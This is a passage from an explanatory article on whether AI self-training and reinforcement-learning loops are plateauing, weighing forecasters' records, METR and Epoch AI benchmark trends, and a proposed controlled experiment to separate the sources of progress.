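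Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected the year to end with at least a million conjectures and open problems solved, including about 99% of current questions. As of early December, published results are nowhere near that. The forecasting record is still a good reason to distrust predictions that AI is about to stall, but it is less useful for judging whether the feedback will cross the threshold, because most of these forecasts concerned the pace of progress, which can be fast on either side of the threshold.

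### What can overall progress reveal about plateaus?

The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the claim that plateaus in self-training are already slowing AI development as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about self-training itself, because an index score can rise for many reasons, including self-training, better algorithms, more computing power and new data from people. METR's published figures don't separate these causes, and ruling out training compute still leaves the other three.

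Suppose each of these four sources used to add 3 points a year, for a total of 12. If self-training then stopped helping and better algorithms began to add 18 points a year, the total would double to 24 despite the plateau in self-training. These numbers are invented, but no published data rule out a milder version of the same pattern.

Epoch AI's results hint that reinforcement learning is still working where answers can be checked. Progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, and suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools. However, it has only about a year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

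This pattern fits the experiments in which training against an outside check improved models further than training on their own grades. It doesn't show that an externally checked loop can keep improving indefinitely. Companies can keep adding new tasks and improving their training methods, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if a loop had levelled off on its old tasks.

A direct test would be to train a leading model for many rounds with the same method, tasks and computing power per round, measuring both single-try scores and pass@k. Companies could then repeat the run with a better algorithm or new tasks to measure how much each contributes. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies for related figures, including training compute for recent models, research spending by type and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning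 also remain largely unpublished.
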